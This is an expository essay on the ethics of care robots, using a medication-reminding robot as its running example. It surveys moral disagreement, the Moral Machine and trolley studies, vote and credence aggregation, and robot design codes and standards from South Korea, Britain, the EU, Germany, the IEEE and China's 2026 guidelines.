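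The survey put the Andersons' work on MedEthEx and GenEth among the systems tested against experts. It put Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2007 program in a weaker category, "face validity", because they had shown only that a few results looked reasonable. It found no evaluation of JEREMY. A proof is stronger than an example in that it can cover every case the program might encounter, but it shows only that the program meets its specification. A proof that the medicine robot always notifies the nurse when the harm score reaches 1 would be no evidence that 1 is the right level.

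The field also had no agreed set of test cases, and only about a third of the machines could explain their output. The survey dates from 2020, before designers began running robots on large language models, so its counts do not cover current systems.

### What a code's author has to supply

Christian List and Franz Dietrich have proposed a general format for moral theories. As Fisher and colleagues explain it, the format can represent a large class of theories by specifying which properties of an action matter in each context and which sets of properties are better than others. Two theories may recommend the same act but differ on why it is right. People who write a code can therefore often agree on what the robot should do without agreeing on a theory, but they must still specify what matters and how much.

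Much of this work consists of defining terms and rules. A utilitarian has to decide whether the nurse's irritation counts, and a Kantian has to decide how to word a maxim. If duties are scored, somebody has to define the difference between some harm and severe harm. If the robot follows default rules, somebody has to rank them. A language model may be able to assess from a conversation whether a patient understands what his tablet is for, but somebody must still specify how much understanding is enough for the robot to accept his refusal to take it.

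A code can assign these decisions to people. One clause might require a nurse who knows the patient to record whether his refusals are fully autonomous and to review this regularly. Another might require the prescribing doctor to record, for each medicine, how serious a missed dose would be and how soon the harm would occur, using a scale that the code defines with examples. Without a common scale, one doctor may enter eight hours for the heart tablet and another sixteen. Under EthEl's principle, if the harm builds evenly to a maximum of 2 over that time, the robot would call for help after two hours in the first case and after four in the second.

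## Whose morality the code should contain

If a robot scores duties or ranks rules, someone has to choose the scores or the ranking, and people disagree about both. Some of these disagreements matter much less to a designer than others.

### Four kinds of disagreement

People may disagree about moral theory but agree on what to do. One nurse accepts a patient's refusal of his heart tablet because he has a right to decide, and another accepts it because patients who feel pressured stop trusting the staff. The robot can accept the refusal under either nurse's reasoning.

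Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make a similar point using metanormative theory, which studies what morality has in common with other sources of standards, such as self-interest. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both say that someone should donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, even if they disagree about why that is a reason. Similarly, a code has to state that a patient's "no" is a reason to stop, but it usually doesn't have to explain why.

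People from different cultures may also give different weight to values they share. A daughter who grew up where families make medical decisions together may expect the robot to tell her about her father's refusal, while his nurse regards this as a breach of confidence. Allen expected that robots would have to work with local social norms, as people do when they deal with strangers. But the robot cannot both tell the daughter and keep the secret, so the code has to specify which it does or name who decides in each care home.

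People who accept the same rule may still apply it differently. Everyone on a ward may agree that the robot should notify a nurse when there is a serious risk, but disagree about whether missing one heart tablet is serious. A code therefore has to settle what counts as a serious risk, as well as state the rule.

Finally, people disagree about facts, such as whether the patient took his tablet at breakfast, or what one missed dose does to his heart. A code should state whose answer the robot should accept on these questions, for instance the prescribing doctor's. It should not contain the answers itself, because they vary from patient to patient and change as medicine advances.

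People can easily mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values. A son who wants the robot to report every tablet his father refuses may seem to care more about safety than about his father's privacy, when he actually believes that missing one tablet could kill his father. A pharmacist might settle that dispute quickly. People need to choose between moral theories only where the theories recommend different acts, for example when a report would help the patient but go against his wishes.

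### What philosophers believe

If the code did have to follow one theory, expert opinion would give a designer little help in choosing it, as a survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) shows. In late 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to answer questions about their views. Most worked in six English-speaking countries, and the rest worked elsewhere but published in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer, so some percentages add up to more than 100.

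| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory? | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6%, other 18.2% |
| Turn a trolley away from five people and towards one? | Turn it 63.4%, don't 13.3%, other 23.4% |
| Push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley? | Don't push 56.0%, push 22.0%, other 22.0% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Moral realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1%, other 11.8% |

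Deontology covers theories of duty such as Kant's, and consequentialism covers theories that judge acts by their outcomes, such as utilitarianism. No theory has a majority among respondents. Virtue ethics is the most popular, but only 25.0 per cent chose it alone. It is among the hardest to program.

The philosophers agreed more on the trolley cases than on moral theory. Among those who picked one of the two main answers, about 83 per cent would turn the trolley and about 72 per cent would not push the man. This somewhat supports the Andersons' hope that ethicists can agree on cases without agreeing on a theory, although nearly a quarter of respondents gave neither main answer.

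The survey covers a narrow group, and Bourget and Chalmers warn that respondents may differ from nonrespondents. They included no questions from non-Western traditions. They do not claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on it.

### What a code would be recording

The survey's question about moral facts belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are about. A moral realist believes that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. To a realist, the clause "accept a competent patient's refusal" is an attempt to state such a fact, much as a dosage table is an attempt to state the safe dose, so everyone who helped write the clause could be mistaken.

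An anti-realist denies that there are moral facts of this kind. On most anti-realist views, the clause records what people care about or have committed themselves to. The clause can still bind them, as a promise does, even though it exists only because people made it.

Suppose an old code let doctors hide a cancer diagnosis from a patient. A realist would say that the code was wrong. An anti-realist might say that people's commitments have changed and that the old practice was bad by the standards they now hold. Both would delete the clause. Neither could simply copy a new one from an opinion poll, because a realist thinks the majority may be wrong and an anti-realist can think that people's quick answers conflict with what they care about most. A drafting committee can therefore include both and still write a code.

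### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known attempt to find out what moral choices the public wants machines to make is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. Visitors chose whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not avoid killing someone. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either hit three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million users in 233 countries and territories.

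Each session contained 13 dilemmas. Between them, the dilemmas varied nine things:

- whether the car swerved or stayed on course;
- whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians;
- whether pedestrians were crossing legally;
- how many characters there were;
- whether they were humans or pets;
- their sex, age, fitness and social status.

Because the website combined these features largely at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered by itself. For example, users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

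The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consisted of Latin America, France and some places France has influenced. The clusters differed mainly in how strongly people held each preference. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern one.

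All these users had chosen to visit the site. Among the 586,000 for whom the researchers had demographic information, only 27 per cent were women, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by age, sex, income and education, the direction and order of the preferences mostly stayed the same. But reweighting cannot correct for other traits that make people want to play such a game. The dilemmas were also unrealistic because they assumed that the car could always identify everyone and predict who would die.

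Even a perfect sample would leave open what to do with the results. People in countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare characters of high status, but that is a terrible reason to build a car that hits homeless people first.

*The Immoral Machine* (2019) objects to programming cars according to what the public is found to prefer. The Blog of the APA's *A Category Mistake* (2022) describes the mistake as deriving an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers have warned against since David Hume. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) also reject the experiment as a basis for policy in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

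Awad and colleagues were more careful than some of this criticism suggests. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, and noted that a German ethics commission had rejected choosing between people by age, which their respondents strongly favored. They thought policymakers should know about such preferences because people may refuse to buy cars or tolerate them on the road if they find the cars' rules unacceptable.

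However, three of these researchers later suggested that a machine could make decisions by aggregating people's answers to about 500,000 dilemmas, according to the Blog of the APA. The objection applies fully to that proposal. In a critique summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Hubert Etienne also argued that the experiment's methods were not sound enough to support automated ethical decisions.

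The designers of a care robot could use a survey of this kind to learn what patients will not tolerate, but not whether what they do tolerate is right. Respondents also click an answer without giving a reason, so readers could not distinguish a considered view from a prejudice.

### Trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website later added a "Classic" mode with three trolley cases. Switch is the familiar case of turning the trolley, and Footbridge is the familiar case of pushing a man in front of it. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person on that track.

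*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people. It included only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three cases. On average across countries, 81 per cent of people would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

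Countries differed in how willing people were to make the sacrifice at all. People in China and Japan, for instance, were much less willing than people in the United States. Willingness was higher in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the three cases. To explain this, the researchers suggested that people distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person for several, and that losing friends is worse where new ones are hard to find. If so, some of the variation may reflect social pressure rather than different ideas about the value of a life.

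This sample was skewed too. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave their details, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were younger than 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. About half of the respondents would push the man off the bridge, compared with 22.0 per cent of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, although the philosophers could also give other answers. A designer who consults only one of these groups is already choosing whose morality the code will contain.

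A code for several countries could follow the pattern in these results by ranking acts from least to most objectionable and letting each country decide how far down the list its robots may go. Most people would probably agree that reminding someone again to take their tablets is easier to justify than lying about who paid for them, and that lying is easier to justify than crushing a tablet into the person's yoghurt. But that is a guess, because people who agree about trolley dilemmas may not agree about medication.

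### Judging the designer instead of the machine

Participants in the Moral Machine judged what a car should do or, in the Classic mode, what a man should do. A design code governs a different act, which is what designers build. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) objects to working out what an individual driver should do and then making that the rule for all autonomous vehicles.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether people make this distinction. They asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners, who will die unless someone diverts it to a side rail, where it will kill one person. Each participant judged a repairman, a repair robot, a robot programmed by the company's engineers, or the engineers, and said whether diverting the train (or programming the robot to divert it) was permissible and whether it should happen.

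| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the robot and the repairman similarly, and the 5.6-point difference in the last column was not statistically significant. But far fewer thought engineers should program the robot to divert the train than thought the robot should divert it. The gap between the engineers and the repairman was smaller, at 7.8 points, and narrowly missed significance.

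Chen and Xie suggest that people may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing policy, or may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. The first explanation also makes sense in a care home. A nurse who lets a crying man skip his tablet is deciding only for him, but a designer who programs a robot to do the same is deciding for every patient who cries.

The effect was found in a single scenario with participants from one country, so its size may not carry over to care robots. Still, anyone who consults the public about a code has good reason to ask what the designers should build as well as what the robot should do.

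### How much people agree in practice

Allen held that people of different theories and faiths agree about much of practical ethics. If so, trolley cases make moral disagreement look worse than it is. Many of the moral questions a medicine robot faces are easy. For example, it should not leave the drug drawer open or wake a whole corridor to remind one person to take their medicine, and no moral tradition is likely to object to either rule.

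But Allen admits that people differ over what counts as harm, which considerably weakens the earlier claim, because so many rules for robots are about harm.

Suppose a robot gives a vegetarian her medicine in a capsule made of gelatin, which comes from animal skin and bones, and does not tell her. A doctor may see no harm, since the drug works and the patient feels fine. The patient may think the robot has seriously wronged her, and a Muslim or Jewish patient might feel the same about gelatin from pigs. They all agree that the robot must not harm patients, but that rule does not help them decide whether it should have given her the capsule.

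Philosophers are also divided about whose harm counts. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 48.0 per cent thought it ordinarily permissible to eat meat and other animal products, while 44.9 per cent favoured vegetarianism or veganism.

Designers can avoid some of these disputes by having the robot ask patients what they object to and record the answers. This works for the capsule because the woman's choice affects hardly anyone else. But when the father wants his refusal kept private and the daughter wants to know about it, somebody needs a procedure for deciding between them.

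### Putting the question to a vote

A vote looks like the fairest way to decide whose morality the code should contain. For example, a care home could ask its patients, their relatives and its nurses what the robot should do after a refusal, and give each group one vote.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Wait | Remind | Notify |
| Relatives | Notify | Wait | Remind |
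| Nurses | Remind | Notify | Wait |

All three rankings are reasonable. Patients want the robot to leave them alone. Relatives want it to tell a nurse, but if it does not tell anyone, they would rather it did not nag. Nurses would like it to try once more before one of them has to go to the patient, but they do not want it to do nothing.

Patients and relatives prefer waiting to reminding, patients and nurses prefer reminding to notifying, and relatives and nurses prefer notifying to waiting. Whichever option the home adopts, two of the three groups would prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

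The home could hold two rounds of voting, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. The option left out of the first round always wins. For example, if the first round is between waiting and reminding, notifying wins. The manager who sets the agenda therefore decides the result. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second does not help, because every option gets three points.

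Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, point out that no way of combining people's preferences has every property one might want, so choosing a method is itself a moral decision. They argue that designers who let the public decide have only moved the moral questions, often to somewhere less visible. Someone still has to decide who gets a say, how to measure their views and how to combine them. The care home, for example, has already decided that relatives count as much as patients. That may be fair for a rule about noise at night, but it is hard to see why relatives should have a vote when a competent man does not want his tablet.

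Even when only one person is deciding, competing considerations still have to be combined. Baum and Slavkovik consider a program that must decide whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl" from a news post. The photograph shows a naked child, which counts in favour of removing it. It is also historically important and in the public domain, which both count in favour of leaving it up. If an option needs at least two considerations in its favour, leaving the photograph up is the only permitted option. If a single consideration against an option rules it out, the program may neither remove the photograph nor leave it up. The two rules therefore give different results from the same facts and values.

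### Weighing theories by how likely they are

Instead of counting votes, a designer can weigh moral theories. Someone who is unsure which theory is correct gives each one a credence, meaning the probability that it is correct. The robot then chooses the act with the highest expected moral value:

EV(a) = Σₜ C(t) × Vₜ(a)

C(t) is the credence in theory *t*, and Vₜ(a) is the score of act *a* under that theory. Baum and Slavkovik give a more general formula that also covers uncertainty about the facts, such as whether the patient has already taken a tablet.

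Suppose the designer has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts the patient's autonomy first and 0.4 in one that puts his welfare first. Under each theory, the favoured act scores 10 and the other scores 0.

| | Credence | Accept the refusal | Notify a nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy theory | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Welfare theory | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected value | | 6 | 4 |
| Expected value with the welfare scale doubled | | 6 | 8 |

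The robot accepts the refusal, by 6 to 4. If the designer instead writes the welfare theory's scores on a scale from 0 to 20, notifying scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the robot calls the nurse. Only the units of the scores have changed, not the welfare theory. Extending the scale by more than half is enough to reverse the robot's decision.

The formula needs a common unit for the two theories, and neither theory supplies one. A designer could require every theory's scores to run from 0 to 10, which would keep the original answer. But this assumes that the stakes are equally high under both theories. That seems wrong if notifying the nurse is a small intrusion under one theory and missing the tablet is a disaster under the other.

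The credences also need a source, and it would be a mistake to use the survey of philosophers, since 32.1 per cent support for deontology does not mean that deontology has a 32.1 per cent chance of being true.

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) rejects this method's assumption that one theory is correct and people just don't know which. Yaacov argues that considerations from different theories can all count in the same case, and that the numbers should stand for how much each consideration matters rather than for anyone's confidence in a theory. This may well describe a patient's refusal better, since both his health and his right to decide seem to matter. But it doesn't solve the problem of scale, because doubling a consideration's scores still has the same effect as doubling its weight.

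### Shared prohibitions and plural judgment

In *Building Moral Robots* (2019), the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon separated two problems that programmers face when they build moral machines. They make beginners' mistakes in ethics, which teaching could correct, and they run into questions that ethicists themselves disagree on and that have no easy solution. Gordon recommended that designers prohibit certain immoral acts and use a pluralistic method for the rest, because following a single theory would build its bias into the robot.

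The prohibitions fit a written code well. People can support "Never force a tablet into a patient's mouth" even if they would never agree on why it is right. But that rule permits waiting, reminding and notifying, so choosing among them in ordinary cases depends mostly on the pluralistic method. The list of prohibitions may also be shorter than expected. Even "Never deceive a patient" may not belong on it, since some of the Australian care workers told residents small untruths to get them to take their medicine.

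Yaacov developed a similar idea into a design for a system of language models, which has not yet been built. A universal layer would exclude moral arguments and acts that nobody could reasonably defend. Within those limits, a local layer would learn how a community weighs its values, so a robot might give more weight to privacy in one country and to security in another. A slower model would reason through hard cases and train a faster one to act in real time.

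Yaacov's own example shows how hard it is to set the universal limits. Mr Johnson, a care home resident with severe cognitive impairment, is resisting essential treatment and endangering the people around him. Weighing consequences favours sedating him at once, respect for his autonomy counts against it, and a kind person would avoid harsh restraint. The robot chooses minimal sedation, gentle physical guidance and reassuring words. Many people would accept this as humane, but others would say that a robot should never sedate or physically guide anyone who is resisting, and would want the universal limits to prohibit it. The limits also favour some moral theories over others, since Yaacov would have them rule out refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though some theories of duty support that refusal.

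In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far different moral theories bear on a case. They describe each case by three numbers that add up to 1, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology. They trained a classifier on 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 more specific theories. Most of the cases came from online forums, and a language model wrote others where the forums had too few. The classifier identified the theory attached to a case with 88.89 per cent accuracy. This could help a committee notice that its members are arguing from different theories, but the accuracy does not show whether the act in a case was right.

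Knoks and Slavkovik explain that a pluralist robot would have to keep track of the reasons against an act even when the act is right. In Ross's theory these reasons remain, which is why someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child still owes the friend an apology. A robot that learns from a single reward number loses this information, because the number can represent an act as good or bad in only one respect. Keeping track of these reasons would also be useful in a code. If the robot notifies a nurse although the patient asked for privacy, a clause could require it to tell the patient what it has done and why.

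### Settings that owners choose

When people cannot agree on a setting, a designer could let each owner choose one. Recent work on pluralism includes versions of this idea. Aijaz and colleagues let the user's preference settle which theory determines the final verdict. Yaacov would let the people concerned decide which values come first, within the universal limits.

This works best for a person who lives alone and owns the robot. If she wants three reminders and no calls to her son, nobody else has to agree, and the manufacturer does not have to impose its own view of a good patient. In a care home, however, the company that runs the home usually owns the robot. A manager might turn off notifications because the night shift is short of staff, or add reminders because the home's records look better when people take their tablets. The patient's preferences would then have no more influence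 than before.

Settings also leave the manufacturer with more power than it may seem, because many people never change the default. Some settings should not exist. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early model called "Cake or Death", in which a machine does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Its best policy is to ask a companion and then do whichever the companion says is ethical, even if that means killing three people. The example may be partly a joke, but a robot that takes all its morality from its owner would likewise kill people if its owner said it was ethical.

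A code can deal with most of this by stating who controls each setting. The patient might choose the number of reminders and who hears about a refusal, while the doctor sets a limit for medicines that are dangerous to miss. The home would have no setting that permits force. The patient's choices should stay in place if he becomes confused, unless someone authorized to decide for him changes them.

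### Rules that a field already has

Arkin avoided choosing a moral theory for his armed robots by starting from the law of war, which states had already negotiated and soldiers already have to follow. Allen described Arkin's book as the first to give a design specification for robots capable of lethal force. In that design, the law of war supplies prohibitions, such as the one against attacking civilians, and the orders for a particular operation determine when the robot must engage a target. The robot may fire only if its orders require it to and no prohibition applies.

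Lawyers, training manuals and past cases help to interpret the rules that states have adopted. These rules have authority because of how states adopted them, so people who would have written them differently can still accept them.

But people can agree on the text of a rule and still disagree about how it applies. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Two officers can both accept this rule and disagree about whether it allows an attack on a particular bridge. A legal rule can also permit something that many people think is wrong. States wrote these rules for human soldiers, and the results of Chen and Xie are a reason to ask whether people would accept the same rules when engineers program them into a machine.

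Health care has its own agreed rules. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to presume that an adult can make decisions unless there is evidence otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough evidence. A robot's designers can therefore write "accept a competent patient's refusal" without first settling how to weigh autonomy against welfare. The Act also gives them a reason not to treat every refusal of a heart tablet as a sign of confusion.

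The Act does not specify how many reminders the robot should give, or whether it should call a nurse after two hours or four. A care home would have to decide this with its patients, their relatives and its nurses. If every option loses a majority vote to some other option, the home can let each competent patient choose for himself, since he is the one who has to take the tablet.

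## The codes of ethics written for robot designers

Since 2007, governments, researchers and standards bodies have written codes of ethics for people who design robots, and two Chinese ministries took further steps on 30 November and 2 December 2026. Most codes cover safety, dignity, privacy and honesty about the fact that a robot is a machine. They differ much more in whom they address and in what happens to designers who ignore them.

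### Early codes from governments and researchers

South Korea's government announced a Robot Ethics Charter in March 2007. According to BBC News's *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007), five experts, including a science fiction writer, were drafting it for release later that year. They planned to cover human control over robots, the data robots collect, and illegal uses. A ministry official worried that some people would treat androids as wives or become addicted to them.

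A draft from that year set out duties for manufacturers, users and robots. Manufacturers were to preserve human dignity and protect information, and users were to respect the robot as a friend. The robot was to be an obedient helper that did not harm people, which gives a designer no more help than Asimov's First Law. The government did not issue the charter on schedule. A 2008 law gave it the power to issue one, but defined the charter as a code of conduct for people who develop, make and use robots, and no longer for the robots themselves.

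In Britain, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and its counterpart for the arts and humanities brought together experts in robotics, law, the arts and social science in September 2010. The group rejected Asimov's approach because it treats a robot as if it were a person who could obey. Its five principles are for people:

- do not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security;
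- design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, as far as practicable;
- use design processes that assure safety and security;
- do not design robots to exploit vulnerable users by deceiving them, and make it clear that a robot is a machine;
- make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for each robot.

The fourth principle matters most in a care home. A resident may enjoy a robot that seems pleased to see her, but she should be able to find out that it is programmed to seem that way. *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* cites a related British rule that users should always be able to "lift the curtain" on a robot controlled by a hidden person. The council offered the principles as a contribution to debate, so a designer who ignores them faces no penalty unless the design also breaks a law.

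Riek and Howard wrote their 2014 code because most consumer robots in the United States went on sale with little or no ethical oversight. They wrote it for product managers and marketers as well as researchers and engineers. Its "prime directive" is respect for people, including their autonomy and their bodily and mental integrity. A robot should treat people at least as respectfully as a human in its place would, as far as feasible.

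Some of the fifteen principles that follow are fairly concrete. A robot should have an obvious off switch and lights or other signals that show its status. Lawyers should be able to reconstruct how it reached a decision. Designers should avoid racist, sexist and ableist designs, and should make a robot humanlike only as far as its purpose requires.

Riek and Howard also discussed problems particular to care. People in therapy can become attached to a robot and end up worse off than before when the project ends and they lose it, so researchers should plan for its removal from the start. A robot that helps someone bathe might need to turn its cameras off. A robot that lifts people needs rules about touching, as human carers do.

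The code's weak point is that five of its principles, including those on privacy, informed consent and off switches, apply only as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow. The designer or the employer will probably be the only one deciding which objectives are reasonable. If the objective is that residents take their tablets, a company could argue that the code allows a camera over every bed.

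On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution is now better known for suggesting a legal status for robots, but its annex contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users. The licence for designers calls for obvious off switches consistent with reasonable design objectives. That clause and several others closely follow Riek and Howard's wording.

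Nobody needs the "licence" to build a robot, and the engineers' code is voluntary. The resolution did not oblige the European Commission to propose the code as law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 later made one of the resolution's ideas compulsory for AI systems in general, by requiring providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

### German rules that set priorities

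A commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated and connected driving in June 2017. Its chairman was Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Unusually, some of the rules settle conflicts. When an accident is unavoidable, protecting human life takes priority over protecting animals or property. Manufacturers may not program a car to choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

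The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another, yet they allow that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. These two clauses are in tension, because a car programmed this way will occasionally steer towards one person to avoid several. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a policy that lowers everybody's risk, before anyone knows who will be in danger, from a decision to sacrifice a particular person. But Chen and Xie's experiment suggests that the public may not find the general policy any easier to accept.

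The commission set no rule for a genuine choice between one human life and another, because it thought such a choice depends too much on the situation to be standardised. In 2021 the German parliament included two of the commission's principles, the priority of human life and the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, in the law on driverless vehicles.

Rules like these would be harder to write for the medicine robot. Almost everyone ranks a child above a parked car, but when a patient refuses a tablet, his health conflicts with his own right to decide.

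### Standards for the design process

The British Standards Institution first published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016, and the current edition dates from 2023. It extends ordinary safety assessment to ethical harm, which includes damage to people's psychological well-being, to society and to the environment. Designers who follow it list the ethical hazards, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, change the design to reduce the risk, and check whether the change worked.

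One hazard of the medicine robot is that residents may stop keeping track of their own tablets and then miss doses whenever the robot is away for repair. The designers might have the robot ask "Which one is due now?" before it gives the answer. They might then test whether residents can still manage without it for a day. A list of values such as dignity and safety would probably not have led the designers to this problem.

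The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 7000 in 2021, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted it the following year. The standard covers any system, not only robots, and does not prescribe particular values. A team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. The team and the people affected then consider three questions, each based on a moral theory: what good and harm the system could cause, how it could change people's character, and which duties it involves. They can add questions from local ethical traditions.

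The team then ranks the values that have come up, derives requirements from them, and records which value each requirement comes from. If residents mention that neighbours can hear the robot, the team might record privacy as a value, require that nobody else learn which drugs a resident takes, and have the robot say "It's eight o'clock" instead of naming the drug.

IEEE 7000 therefore requires the team to do the ranking that most codes omit, but it cannot ensure that the ranking is good. A company could follow every step and still put the night shift's convenience above the residents' privacy. However, it would have a written record of that decision, which a regulator or court might later ask to see.

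### China's guidelines for robot research

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. More general texts came first. The ministry's announcement *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) set out six basic and 18 specific requirements for everybody who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. *Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines*, issued in Shanghai in 2024, forbade designs that endanger human life, dignity or freedom and called for ethical norms that humanoid robots themselves should follow.

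The 2026 guidelines are for research institutions and researchers. As the People's Daily reporter Gu Yekai (2026) explained in *Intelligent Robot Development Gets Ethical Guidelines*, they are for reference, so they are advisory. They set five principles:

- put people first and improve their well-being;
- keep robots safe and controllable, under human oversight;
- protect privacy and collect no more data than necessary;
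- be fair and inclusive;
- take responsibility, and make failures traceable.

Hardly anyone would object to these, and the requirements that go with them are more interesting. Wen Jinghua (2026) described them in *China Issues Ethical Guidelines to Regulate Intelligent Robot Development*. A robot must be conspicuously marked as a robot, and it must not hide this or mislead people by imitating a human. Humans must be able to step in, take control, and pause, adjust or stop the robot when necessary.

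Stricter requirements apply to robots for children, old people and people with disabilities. Developers must carry out a separate risk assessment and guard against excessive reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. If a robot offers long-term companionship, they must assess how attached people may become and how hard it may be to stop using it, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger emotional attachment.

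The ban on those goals is easier to check than most rules about emotions, because an auditor can look at what the developers measured and rewarded when they trained the robot, without judging how lonely a resident is. But a robot can foster attachment even if nobody made attachment a goal. If its developers reward it for keeping residents contented, it may learn that residents are most contented when they talk to it all day. The required assessment of attachment could detect this if someone repeats it after the robot is in use.

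Robots that keep learning also face stricter requirements. Developers must define which decisions the robot may make alone and at which points a human must confirm. *Unleash Robots' Potential for Innovation, Hold the Line on Human Safety* (Liu Yin, 2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, adds that developers should reassess the risks after a major update, a new function, an increase in autonomy or a change in where the robot works. A robot that had delivered only vitamins would need a new assessment before it delivered heart tablets.

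Gong Ke, a member of the committee that wrote the guidelines, told Liu that robots need more than a general code for AI because a robot's mistake may be a physical act that nobody can reverse, while engineers can sometimes undo a program's mistake. Li Tao of Nankai University read the first principle as putting human safety before technical efficiency, and said that oversight means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that standard, a nurse responsible for 40 residents may not be overseeing the robot, even if she carries a red button.

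Li's ranking is sensible but covers an easy conflict, since few people would defend a robot that knocks residents over to finish its round on time. The principles do not rank safety against privacy or against a person's own decision, although these conflicts arise daily with care robots.

### A planned mandatory standard for humanoids

Two days later, on 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed going further, with a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. It announced that it would take comments on the project from 3 to 9 December. *China Plans a Standard on the Ethical Design of Humanoid Robots* (Zhou Yuan and Zhang Zhongren, 2026) describes what the standard is meant to contain.

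A humanoid would have to make clear that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. It would have to limit "excessive" emotional companionship, and developers could not design it to draw users into emotional dependence. Users could turn off its emotional mode with a single control, and would have to confirm intimate physical contact. Each machine would have a unique code that nobody can alter. The standard would also cover personal data, including consent, automatic protection in private settings, and permanent destruction of the data when the owner scraps the robot.

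Some news reports make the plan sound more advanced than it is. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) refers to "draft rules" and gives the wrong month for their release. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, also calls the document a draft, but explains that it is one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids. The others cover areas such as electrical safety, chargers and data recording. On 5 December the comment period was still open, and manufacturers had no finished text to follow.

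The standard would be mandatory, unlike nearly all the earlier codes. Under Chinese law, companies may not make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to write this one. They know what is technically possible, but they would also benefit from requirements that their own robots already meet.

Much will depend on how the codes' terms are defined. If a humanoid lifts a resident out of bed every morning, must she confirm the contact each time, and who confirms it if she has dementia? A small permanent light or a spoken announcement every ten minutes would make clear that the machine is a robot, but the announcements would keep people awake. "Excessive" companionship is even harder to define. Four hours a day with a robot might be a bad sign if a man has stopped seeing his friends, but a good one if he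 previously had nobody to talk to.

### What the codes borrow from moral philosophy

The European Parliament's code borrows most plainly, adopting Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Riek and Howard's respect for persons is close to Kant's ban on treating people merely as a means, and so is the German rule against offsetting victims. BS 8611 is nearer to utilitarianism, since it weighs the likelihood of a harm against its severity. Virtue ethics appears almost only in the questions in IEEE 7000, which is unsurprising because a code for designers consists mostly of product requirements.

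The codes mostly leave out Ross's problem, which is what to do when two duties conflict.

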